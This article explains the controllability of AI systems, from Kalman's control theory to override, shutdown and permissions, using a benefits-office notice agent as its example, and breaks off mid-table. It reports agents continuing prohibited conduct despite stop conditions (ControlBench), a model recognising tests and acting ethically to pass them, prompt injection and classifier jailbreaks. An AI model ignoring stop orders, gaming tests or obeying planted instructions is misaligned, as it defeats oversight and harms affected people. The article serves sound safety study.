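# Controllability of AI Systems: Override, Shutdown and the Release of Outputs

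## What controllability means

An AI system is controllable if a person or other outside controller can observe its state and move it to a wanted state in time. The term "controllability" comes from control engineering, where it has had an exact mathematical meaning since 1960. Standards bodies and AI researchers now use it more loosely for the requirement that people be able to direct, correct and stop an AI system and decide whether to release its outputs.

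Suppose a city benefits office uses software that reads case files, works out who has been overpaid, and drafts and posts a repayment notice to each of them. To direct the software, the office needs a way to make an instruction such as "leave out anyone with an appeal pending" take effect. To correct it, an officer who spots a wrong sum needs a way to replace that sum without interrupting the rest of the work. If the office learns at eleven in the morning that a faulty data feed has doubled everyone's recorded income, somebody has to stop the run before the noon post and know which notices have already gone. To hold back a single notice, the office needs somewhere for finished notices to wait, but this software posts each one as soon as it is drafted. An office can easily have two or three of these powers and lack the rest.

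### From a model's output to an action

The software is built around a model, a trained network that turns an input into an output. By itself, a model only produces text, images or requests for action. The AI system is the model together with the programs, accounts, tools and people through which its outputs take effect. A tool is a program that the system can call, for example to look up an address or send a letter. A credential is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service, and revoking it removes that access. An agent is an AI system, such as the notice software, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools under limited supervision.

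To send a letter, the model produces a line of text that names the letter-sending tool, a case number and the draft. The letter goes out only after an ordinary program reads that line, checks its form, logs in to the mailing service with the office's credential and hands over the letter. If the program discards the line, or the mailing service no longer accepts the credential, the letter is not sent, whatever the model has produced. Much of the control over an AI system therefore needs no cooperation from the model. Nor can the model end a run by announcing that it has ended, because the run ends when the program stops.

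The controller is whoever exercises control from outside the system. An override replaces, reverses or disregards one of the system's decisions while the system keeps running. A shutdown ends the system's operation or the part of it that causes harm. Interruptibility means that the system can be shut down while it is running. A release gate is a check that an output must pass before it reaches the public, another system or an official record. Stop authority is the recognised right to order a shutdown, which a technician who is able to cut the power may not have.

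### The idea in control theory

The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave the exact definition in his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, where he asked which properties of a machine limit what any controller could do with it. In his theory, a machine's state is the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. Kalman called a state controllable if some input signal brings the machine from that state to its equilibrium in finite time, and he called the machine completely controllable if every state is controllable.

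For a linear system that moves in steps, the condition is short. Write

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x is a list of n state variables, the matrix A describes how the state develops if left alone, u is the controller's input and B describes which variables the input touches directly. The system is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that n of its columns are independent of one another. The reason is that an input acts on the state first as B, a step later as AB, a step after that as A²B. After n steps the inputs can have added any combination of these columns to the state, and nothing else. Waiting longer does not help, because once a new column repeats what the earlier ones already cover, all later columns do too.

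Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed for the continuous-time case that the rank of the controllability matrix also equals the number of state variables the inputs can influence. If the rank is less than n, the total number of state variables, the variables can be chosen so that they form two groups, and neither the inputs nor the first group affects the second.

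For example, the state of a cart on a frictionless track is its position p and velocity v. If the matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then at each step p increases by v and v stays the same.

- With B = (0, 1) the input is a throttle that changes the velocity. Then AB = (1, 1), which is no multiple of (0, 1), so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. From p = 3 and v = 1, the inputs −5 and then 4 bring it to rest at zero: after the first step p = 4 and v = −4, after the second both are 0.
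- With B = (1, 0) the input is a hand that shifts the cart along the track without changing its speed. Then AB = (1, 0) again, the rank is 1, and no sequence of inputs alters the velocity.

The second cart's controller can hold the position at zero by cancelling the drift at every step. But the velocity is still 1, so the cart rolls off as soon as the pushing stops, which an observer who looks only at the position would not expect. Similarly, if an officer corrects each wrong notice as it appears while the faulty data feed stays in place, the errors will return when the corrections stop.

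Kalman also considered inputs of limited strength. If the system's state does not grow by itself, weak inputs can still bring it back to zero from any starting point, given enough time. If part of the state grows by itself, the controller can recover only from a bounded region of states. An example is the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1. From 0.9, full braking (u = −1) gives 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, and u = −0.4 then brings the state to zero. From 1.1, full braking gives 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and so on without limit. The available braking is the same in both cases, which differ only in how early the controller used it.

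### From every state to a safe state

People who ask for controllable AI want both less and more than the rank condition guarantees. They don't need to be able to steer the notice agent into every possible state, only into a safe one, where the stopped system no longer causes harm, including harm from the stop itself. For example, stopping the agent partway through a batch could leave notices without their second page, where the deadline is given. Kalman's own definition, with its single target, is already close to this requirement. But people also need the system to reach the safe state soon enough to prevent harm. If the post leaves at noon, the agent must be stopped safely before then, and the rank condition guarantees only that this can be done in finite time.

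Unlike a cart, which does not process its operator's messages, an AI agent may treat an order to stop as one more input, and its next output then depends on how it interprets that order. Linear control theory therefore has no counterpart to corrigibility, the property that a system does not resist or manipulate attempts to correct it or switch it off.

No one can write down A and B for a modern language model either. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, adapt as much of the theory as they can. In their description of a deployed model, the controller, such as a person typing prompts, intervenes at each exchange and observes some feature of the model's reply, but cannot read or change the internal state of the world the model is acting in. Controllability then depends on the reachable set, which contains the outputs the controller can bring about by some sequence of interventions.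 No formula gives this set, so researchers estimate it by running many random sequences of interventions and recording the outputs. *GenCtrl* (2026) provides a sampling algorithm for this, with probabilistic guarantees. Amo Alonso and Pavone require an output to be reachable from all but a small fraction of starting prompts, because if they required every starting prompt, a single hostile one would empty the set.

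One experiment tested whether turn-by-turn corrections could make the text of Gemma3-4B, a small language model, more or less formal. After five turns, the controllable set covered barely half the range of formality, at a tolerance of one starting prompt in ten. The experiment covers only one model and one stylistic feature, but it shows that being able to give a model instructions doesn't guarantee being able to get the result, even where nothing is at stake and the model has no reason to resist. It has little bearing on shutdown, which need not go through the prompt.

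*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026), a paper on what AI safety requires, proposes a definition for agents that is closer to the office's needs. Under this definition, a controllable system can be reliably interrupted, overridden, redirected and constrained by explicit signals while it runs, and it works normally when no such signal is present. The last condition rules out a machine that is always off.

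### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC TS 8200

In April 2024 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) published *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), which describes controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in a system's functioning. To be controllable, a system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and to accept and execute instructions that move it from one state to another. These conditions resemble what control engineers call observability and controllability, but are stated without the mathematics.

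The first condition takes more design than it may seem to. ISO/IEC recommend that a system's states be meaningful for its business logic, last long enough for tests, be observable by qualified people (through logs, for instance) and be reachable through defined operations. A notice agent whose log shows only "running" all day doesn't meet these recommendations. One with separate states for drafting, awaiting approval, sending and paused could meet them, provided there is a command that pauses it.

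Control points are the parts of a system's interface where a controller can act, such as a function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The set of control points that serve one purpose is the span of control for that purpose. For example, the span of control for stopping outgoing mail might contain the queue's pause command and the switch that disables the mailing credential.

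When the officer steps in at eleven, taking over the control points is called engagement of control, and it may include a confirmation that the officer now has them. Releasing them is disengagement. Together they make up a control transfer, the handover from one controller to the next. ISO/IEC distinguish a transfer from the use of a control, and the distinction matters in the notice run. If an automatic scheduler was in charge of the queue and never released it, the officer may pause the queue at 11:05 and the scheduler may restart it at 11:10. During a transfer, the program may have no record of whether the mailing service received the last letter, and the officer may not know how many notices are already out. A transfer also has a cost of control, which ISO/IEC define to include the resources spent, such as time, energy and material, and the outside effects of exercising control. Ideally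 a handover keeps these within reasonable limits and interrupts the system as little as possible.

Two of the definitions are stricter than ordinary usage. A state is safe only if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones, so an agent counts as unsafe if nobody can establish what it is doing, even if it is doing nothing wrong. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions", for example because a connection has failed, a component is defective, resources have run out or security has broken down. A run that produces flawless notices but no longer receives commands is out of control in this sense.

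ISO/IEC also hold that an AI system does not control itself. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. This fits the split between model and program described above. The specification also covers how to test such controls, but deliberately leaves open who should be in charge of them.

### Controllability and its neighbours

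Alignment is the effort to make a model's behaviour follow human preferences and rules, mostly through training. A well-aligned agent that writes correct and considerate notices could still be uncontrollable if it runs on a contractor's server that nobody at the office can reach. When a court suspends repayments on a Friday evening, it would go on posting notices. A badly aligned agent might draft harsh demands because its training rewarded closed cases, yet remain controllable because an officer must approve every draft and the office can revoke its credential in a minute. According to Li and colleagues, alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns whether it stays subject to authority when the default is not good enough.

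ControlBench tests that gap with 900 tasks that draw an agent towards prohibited conduct, such as gathering information about internal systems, despite an explicit restriction or stop condition. An agent using OpenClaw software and the GPT-5.2 model continued the prohibited conduct in 63% of the tasks. Adding publicly available safety skills reduced this to 58%, and a more tightly managed selection of skills reduced it to 59%. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a caution and continued with intermediate steps towards the same goal.

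Li and colleagues built the tasks with jailbreak techniques, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, so 63% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. GPT-5.2 has also since had successors. More important, the agent received the restriction as part of the task text. The experiment therefore showed a failure to obey written instructions, with some add-on safeguards in place, and none of the three set-ups fully implemented the outside control that the paper recommends. This is good evidence that alignment training does not provide a reliable stop command, but it does not show how well a program that cuts off the agent's tools would have worked.

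Many definitions of trustworthy AI require explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for an output. In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic for complex models and propose controllable AI instead (unrelated to the control-theory framework of the same name). They start from the assumption that no AI system deserves trust. A shorter version by Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger has two requirements: controls that detect when a system deviates too far from its target or typical behaviour, and methods to recalibrate it or shut it down when it does. Explanation is then one of several ways to detect problems. They point out that anyone can tell when human digestion has gone badly wrong, even though science still does not understand many of its functions. Kieseberg and colleagues add that they would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy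 in a cancer-detection system to get explanations, and that human drivers often cannot explain why they overlooked a car.

Their proposed controls include sanity checks on results, a second model trained on different data to set the bounds for those checks, fixed rules that overrule the model, fail-safes triggered by certain events, and a "destructive backdoor" that shuts the system off completely. They concede that the backdoor conflicts with security, since most security researchers would call it a weakness. An office could apply such controls to a wholly opaque model by blocking any notice for an implausibly large sum. The opposite case is a simple rule-based program that prints an exact reason for every notice and posts the notice immediately, which makes it perfectly explainable but leaves nobody able to hold a notice back.

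The weak point of the proposal is its first requirement. A demand for ten million is easy to catch, but a demand for an ordinary sum from a person who owes nothing fits the usual pattern, and someone has to understand the case to catch it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that human review in general depends on being able to detect failures, and that further review can make up for a reviewer's lapses of attention but not for a lack of the understanding needed to see a given type of failure. Detection without explanation seems defensible where harmful errors are obvious, but much less so where they look normal.

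Human oversight is the term people most often confuse with control. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two by timing and level. Control is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews past events or takes place at the level of management and policy, and it aims to detect problems, repair them and improve incentives. A car's fuel injection is controlled without live oversight, because it works too fast for anyone to supervise and engineers set its limits in advance. An audit of last month's logs is oversight without control, as is a bank's discovery of a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. Some people seem to exercise control but do not, such as an employee whose job is to approve each decision in a process that was never built to act on a refusal.

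ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The apparent conflict with the audit example comes mostly from different meanings of oversight. Manheim and Homewood agree that oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to act through; only backward-looking oversight can do without one. They add that whether something counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human quality inspector can be described as a machine under outside oversight or as a single system with a control component. Management decides which description to use, and the choice can affect how people run the system. The same applies to a review desk at the benefits office.

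"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and the United Nations talks on such weapons that followed, and notes that it still has no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it its best-known theoretical basis, using an account of moral responsibility in which the mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it and must be the responsible agent's own. Meaningful human control is therefore mainly about who can answer for an outcome, whereas controllability is about whether anyone can change it.

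A system can be controllable without anyone having meaningful control over it. For example, a clerk may have a working stop button but have to approve nine hundred notices an hour with no idea how the agent calculates them. It is harder to find a case of meaningful control over a system that is not controllable. Suppose an official understands the agent, set its rules, tested it and approved a batch of letters that nobody can recall once posted. The official may be fully answerable for those letters, and Liu and Xu say that responsibility can persist without constant operational control. But they also require that people can intervene effectively when a system goes wrong, so on their account the official had meaningful control only until the letters were posted.

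### Where control can act

Control can act on the notice agent in three places. The first is its inputs: the instructions, the case files and the data feed, where the doubled incomes came in. The second is the model's internal workings, which developers can change through training or adjust while it generates text. According to Li and colleagues, these internal methods are all limited because they shape what a model is likely to do, not what the deployed system must do when someone in authority steps in.

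The third place is the outputs, including requests for action. Li and colleagues propose that every tool call pass, before it runs, through a layer that can block it, redirect it, pause the run or end it. Amo Alonso and Pavone call intervention at this level the last line of defence and warn against relying on it alone, because the model's inner computation has already finished by the time a person responds to an output. That may be too late for an agent that talks to people live, but it need not be for the benefits office, since a finished draft harms nobody until the program posts it.

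## Control over inputs and internal workings

An AI system is usually easiest to control at its inputs, because nobody has to correct the effects of a bad record or request that never reaches the model. In the benefits office, an ordinary program could compare each morning's income data with the previous day's and reject the feed if the typical income had jumped by more than a fifth. This check would have caught the doubled incomes before the agent drafted any notices, but it would miss a feed that was wrong for only thirty people.

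The office can also restrict who may give the agent requests, for instance by accepting them only from officers who have logged in. Claimants' letters are harder to deal with because the agent has to read them to do its job, and the model receives both letters and officers' instructions as text. If a claimant wrote "close this case and cancel the debt", the agent might do it. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is known as prompt injection. Li and colleagues consider it especially important for agents because the planted text can hijack the steps that follow. The office therefore needs a rule about whose instructions the agent should follow.

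### Ranking instructions

Developers handle conflicting instructions by ranking them. The rules of the developer, the company that trained the model, come first, followed by those of the operator, the business or office that builds a service on the model, and then those of the user. Documents and search results have no authority of their own. In the notice run, the developer might forbid threats and the office might forbid notices to anyone with an appeal pending, while the officer using the model chooses which district to process first. If the officer asks the model to include the appeal cases, it should follow the office's rule and treat the claimant's letter only as information.

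A program joins all these texts into one long sequence, with markers that show where each part came from, and developers train the model on examples in which the right answer follows the higher-ranked text. The ranking is weak because this training gives the model only a learned tendency to favor some text over other text, whereas ordinary software prevents an account without administrator rights from running an administrator's command. Li and colleagues cite studies in which models often failed to put the higher-ranked system instructions above conflicting ones from users.

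### Classifiers and routing on Claude Fable 5

An input classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model for forbidden subjects. When it finds one, a program can refuse the request, alert somebody or send the request elsewhere. Anthropic chose to send such requests elsewhere when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this applies to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers.

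The routing works in four steps:

1. A user sends Fable 5 a request.
2. The classifiers check whether it asks for a restricted task. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, they also fire if Fable 5 is asked to produce a harmful output.
3. If a classifier fires, the system runs the request again on a weaker model, in the same conversation. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August it was Opus 5.
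4. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, as the analyst firm Constellation Research reported.

Someone with a harmless question therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker gets only as much help as the weaker model can give. Routing also let Anthropic offer different capabilities to different users without training two models. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

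The safeguards caused many false alarms. They fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate was uneven. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries, and that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and explained that in its own tests the model could significantly help someone trying to make a bioweapon. Legitimate and harmful biology requests are also hard to tell apart, since developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

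Some false alarms are unavoidable, and when malicious requests are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is malicious.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier restricts. This cut biology fallbacks, the cases handed to the weaker model, by about 85%, while dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed restricted. In the invented example, an 85% cut would leave about 1,500 blocked requests, which could include all 95 malicious ones or far fewer. The 85% figure therefore measures convenience but not how much protection remains.

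Attackers also look for wordings that a classifier misses. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use one such jailbreak, which had prompted US export controls on the models. This is a good result against a known technique, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one. To find new techniques before attackers do, Anthropic built an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, could find together.

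### Permissions set before a task begins

A classifier has to recognise a bad request. A permission limits what the system can do even if nobody recognises it. Before the run starts, the office decides which tools the program will offer the model, which records the agent's credential opens and how many letters its account can post. During the run, the program compares each request for action with these limits and discards whatever falls outside them. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, propose that all AI workflows run under policies of this kind, written in a form that machines can read. A policy for the notice agent might contain these lines:

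- Read case files on overpayments, and no others.
- Put letters in the mailing queue, up to 2,000 a day.
- Never demand more than a fixed sum.
- Never change a claimant's bank details.

A sentence planted in a letter may still lead the model to request a change of bank details, but the request fails because the agent's credential does not give it access to those records. These limits have to be set before the run starts. If the agent can ask for wider permissions partway through, the limits hold only if the officer handling the request enforces them.

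### Whether instructions are enough

Instructions take less work to write than permissions and cover situations that no list foresees, so an office might reasonably ask why it can't just tell the agent what not to do. Li and colleagues discuss a version of this view, in which better-aligned models will eventually absorb safety rules, the ranking of instructions and deference to oversight. Their ControlBench results, from an agent using GPT-5.2, are evidence against relying on models to do this now.

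Each task combined an objective, a restriction, a forbidden course of action and a criterion for judging the result. The agent worked in an isolated container where it could read and write files, run commands and use the web. The researchers had planted fake passwords, cloud keys and a private key in the container. One task asked for a guide to managing keys securely, and told the agent to first collect the real production keys so they could be blacked out in screenshots. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged the whole record of the session. It could count a session as a failure even if the agent refused in its final answer, because the agent might already have read the passwords by then.

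The failure rates varied a good deal by type of task:

| Type of task | No added safeguards | Public safety skills | Automatically selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| All six types | 63% | 58% | 59% |

Attempts to extract hidden prompts and settings succeeded in 60–63% of cases in all three set-ups. Because each of the six types had 150 tasks, the other three types must have had an average success rate of about 50% without added safeguards.

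The safeguards' small effect is less surprising given that the skills consisted largely of written directives, and the agent was already failing to follow written instructions. The researchers put these directives, such as one to refuse to archive sensitive system folders automatically, into a text file that the agent received at the start of a session. The automatic version drew new directives from earlier failures and added up to eight per session. Even the drop of four or five points may not be due to the directives. Sessions with safeguards were limited to 600 seconds and five retries, compared with 900 seconds and eight retries without them, so the agent had less time to do something forbidden.

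The alignment training and guardrails tested did not reliably make this agent obey a higher-priority signal during execution. Li and colleagues observed that agents often treated control signals as "conversational preferences". But the restrictions were part of the task text, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how a model would respond to a separate stop order that arrives mid-run from a source it has learned to rank higher.

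Instructions are also less reliable than permissions more generally, because the agent processes an instruction together with the task, the case file and the claimant's letter, and any of these can outweigh it. A separate program enforces permissions, and the claimant's letter cannot affect it. If the agent follows the rule about appeals 999 times in 1,000, a run that covers 5,000 people with appeals pending will still send notices to about five of them. A program that checks the appeal field before it accepts a notice will block all of these, as long as the field is correct. If the office updates that field only on Fridays, the program will let through notices to people who have appealed since the last update.

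Defenders of instructions can reply that permissions are coarse, since an agent that needs permission to send correct letters can also use it to send cruel or mistaken ones. Many ControlBench tasks exploit this by splitting a harmful goal into steps that an agent might need for legitimate work, such as listing a folder or reading a configuration file. The agent failed most often on tasks that involved gathering internal information. A list of allowed tools would also help least there, because the forbidden conduct is mostly reading. Finer permissions would help, and the simplest is to keep real keys out of any folder the agent can open. But somebody has to foresee each misuse, and a list that is too strict also blocks legitimate work.

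This reply is correct about permissions and is a good reason to supplement them with instructions and checks on finished outputs. It does not justify using an instruction alone where a permission would work.

### The Controllable AI System framework

Li and colleagues propose a framework, the Controllable AI System, that would turn instructions into enforceable limits wherever possible. Its control layer, which every tool call has to pass, has six functions:

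- Authority defines which instructions outrank which, so that an officer's order to pause beats the agent's plan to finish the batch.
- Policy specifies what the agent may do and under what conditions.
- Constraint compilation translates general safety requirements into conditions that a program can check.
- Runtime monitoring follows the agent's behaviour, its proposed actions and the level of risk as the run proceeds.
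- Intervention blocks or redirects an action, or pauses or ends the run.
- Audit logging records these events and decisions so that people can inspect them later.

Constraint compilation seems to be the hardest of the six. The rule "Leave out anyone with an appeal pending" can be turned into a check on one field in the case file, but "Be considerate to people in hardship" can't be reduced to a check like that. A program that blocked every letter containing the word "immediately" would miss most inconsiderate letters. For rules like the second, the office would still depend on the model's training or on a person who reads the letters.

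The framework also requires control to persist. Suppose the program blocks a demand letter to a claimant with an appeal pending, and the agent then tries to email the same demand. A filter that checks only letters would let the email through. A control layer that had marked the whole case as closed to demands would block both, and would keep doing so however the agent rephrased its plan.

Nobody has built this system, which Li and colleagues call a design target, so nobody has measured how far it would reduce the 63%. They expect drawbacks, including blocked work, needless interruptions and new ways for the system to fail.

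### Reading a network's activity

The methods described so far leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also work on its internal workings. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to that list before passing it on. These numbers are called activations, and they change with every text. The weights, which determine what each layer adds, stay fixed after training. A developer can read the activations, alter them during a run, or alter the weights.

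Developers usually monitor a model through its outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This method is becoming less reliable, which makes reading the model's internal workings more urgent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that sees only the text could miss reasoning that the model didn't write out.

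*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for reading activations by translating them into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation a into a description, and the second learns to turn that description back into an activation â. Training rewards both copies for making â close to a. If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must contain information about it.

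The descriptions need not carry information in a form that a human reader would understand correctly, because the training does not explicitly reward them for being readable or faithful. The two networks could in principle end up using a code that people cannot read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they examined. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

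Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. By measuring and altering these concepts, they found reasoning that did not appear in the output. But this method would miss the much larger volume of automatic processing that they found underneath these concepts.

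Another approach, which needs fewer resources, uses single neurons, the small units inside each layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in openly available models by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

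Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which proved difficult, to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. An alarm from such a monitor seems a good enough reason to pause a run and investigate, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Monitoring activations also requires access to them, which a benefits office that rents its model over the internet will not normally have.

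### Steering by changing activations

Steering alters a model's behaviour while it runs and leaves the weights alone. In its simplest form, a program replaces the activations h at some layer with

h + αv

where v is a list of numbers associated with some property and α sets the strength. To find v for formality, for instance, a researcher can run the model on formal and informal texts and subtract one average activation from the other. A negative α pushes the model away from the property.

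Anthropic used this method in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly corrected for the model's response to being tested, so 8% is not an exact measure of how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. The result does show that steering can change important behaviour, and that a vector aimed at one property can shift another. A developer who left the same vector on in a public product might get a worse-behaved model.

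Finding a usable vector may not take much effort. Shone and Dunlap found that vectors taken from single neurons steered a model about as well as trained vectors. They describe a neuron as adding its own fixed vector to the activations in proportion to how strongly it fires, which depends on the context. Simple steering is imprecise partly because it adds the vector everywhere. A vector meant to soften the tone of a repayment notice would also be active while the model writes the sum and the deadline, so the office would have to test whether those stayed correct. If α is too large, the activations move outside the range that later layers learned to handle, and the text deteriorates.

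### Retraining and editing

Changes to a model's weights are lasting and apply in every conversation with the altered model. A developer can't use them to stop a faulty run that is already under way, because preparing, testing and releasing a new version takes time. It is also hard to predict how broadly they will affect the model's behaviour. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent trained to write considerate repayment notices might still be harsh when an office starts using it for eviction cases.

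Unlearning is a more targeted kind of retraining that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and leave the rest intact. The usual evidence of success is that the model gets more questions on the subject wrong. Shone and Dunlap examined the internal workings of publicly available models after unlearning on cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In the methods whose effect generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a learned response to a trigger. On this account, the dangerous subject is the trigger, and it makes the model answer badly even though the facts remain in the weights.

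Actually removing the facts from a model would have an advantage over Fable 5's routing, because an attacker who got past the classifier still could not obtain them. If unlearning only hides the facts, most of that advantage disappears, since someone who disables the trigger could recover them. Unlearning would also be harder to adjust than routing. Anthropic could lift a classifier for the cyberdefenders using Mythos 5 and keep it for everyone else, whereas changing the weights would have required a second version of the model.

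## Human override of a system's decisions

Checks on inputs and changes to the model reduce the number of wrong decisions but don't eliminate them. A human can then override a single wrong decision while the system continues processing the other cases, for example by changing a demand for €900 to the €90 that the recipient owes.

An override differs from prior approval in what happens when nobody acts. If the office requires approval, a notice waits until an officer agrees to it, so an officer's day off delays the notices. If officers can only override, the notice goes out unless someone steps in, so a day off lets every mistake through. An appeal comes later and depends on the recipient realising that the notice is wrong and objecting, perhaps after paying. Manheim and Homewood therefore class appeals as remedial oversight rather than control. Shutting the system down would also prevent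 the wrong demand, but it would hold up the correct notices too.

People who approve a system's decisions, override them or hear appeals against them all have to tell right decisions from wrong ones. Much of the research on human reviewers therefore applies to all three tasks, and to review before publication.

### Conditions for an effective override

According to the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), people can override a decision only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. They also need the authority to change the decision and a system that carries out the change.

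Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can answer complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do". Such a clerk may see what is wrong but has no authority to fix it. Even formal permission to override the system may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding must not harm a person's career. An officer whose manager counts closed cases per hour has a reason not to override doubtful notices.

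The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had authority and working controls in 1979, but misleading instrument readings led them to override the automatic safety system and make an accident much worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps that the safety system had started. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

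The University of York recommends that overseers have sources of knowledge independent of the system, because otherwise they may simply click "OK". If an agent mistakenly doubles a claimant's income, its summary of the case will contain the same mistake, so an officer needs the claimant's payslips to notice it.

Crootof and colleagues cite Tesla's Autopilot as an example of a system that gives people too little time to react, describing it as handing control to the driver milliseconds before a crash. The University of York argues that if people cannot react fast enough, they have to exercise control before the system operates. They can decide not to deploy it, or they can give it an automatic off switch, like the ones that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range.

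Lack of skill contributed to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected. The crew had little training in flying by hand at that altitude, and one pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Reliable automation can create this problem because it gives people less practice at the tasks they must take over when it fails.

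In 2017, the crew's steering commands on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* did not reach the rudder. Crootof and colleagues report that the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. Unknown to him, this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station had it. The ship seemed unsteerable and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. On a smaller scale, a human correction can also fail to take effect if an officer changes a sum in the case file after the agent has copied the old sum into the mailing queue.

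### Checking who gives the order

The more reliably a system obeys overrides, the more damage an impostor can do with one. If the notice agent accepts corrections as text, it could mistake a letter from a claimant posing as a supervisor for a real correction. An ordinary program outside the model should therefore handle authentication, or verifying who is giving a command. The officer logs in with a personal credential, and the program checks that this officer may change this case. It then records the old and new decisions and passes on the correction. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) on how AI risk is moving from information to behaviour and the physical world. This shift makes a forged command more dangerous.

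Strict checks also delay genuine corrections. An office could reasonably ask for less proof from someone who wants to hold a notice for an hour than from someone who wants to cancel a debt or release a blocked payment. A false hold is easy to undo, although a large number of them could stop the office from sending mail.

### When review adds errors

A genuine override by a well-equipped officer can still be a mistake. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the officer corrects 40% of the wrong ones but reverses 3% of the right ones.

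| | 50 wrong decisions | 950 right decisions |
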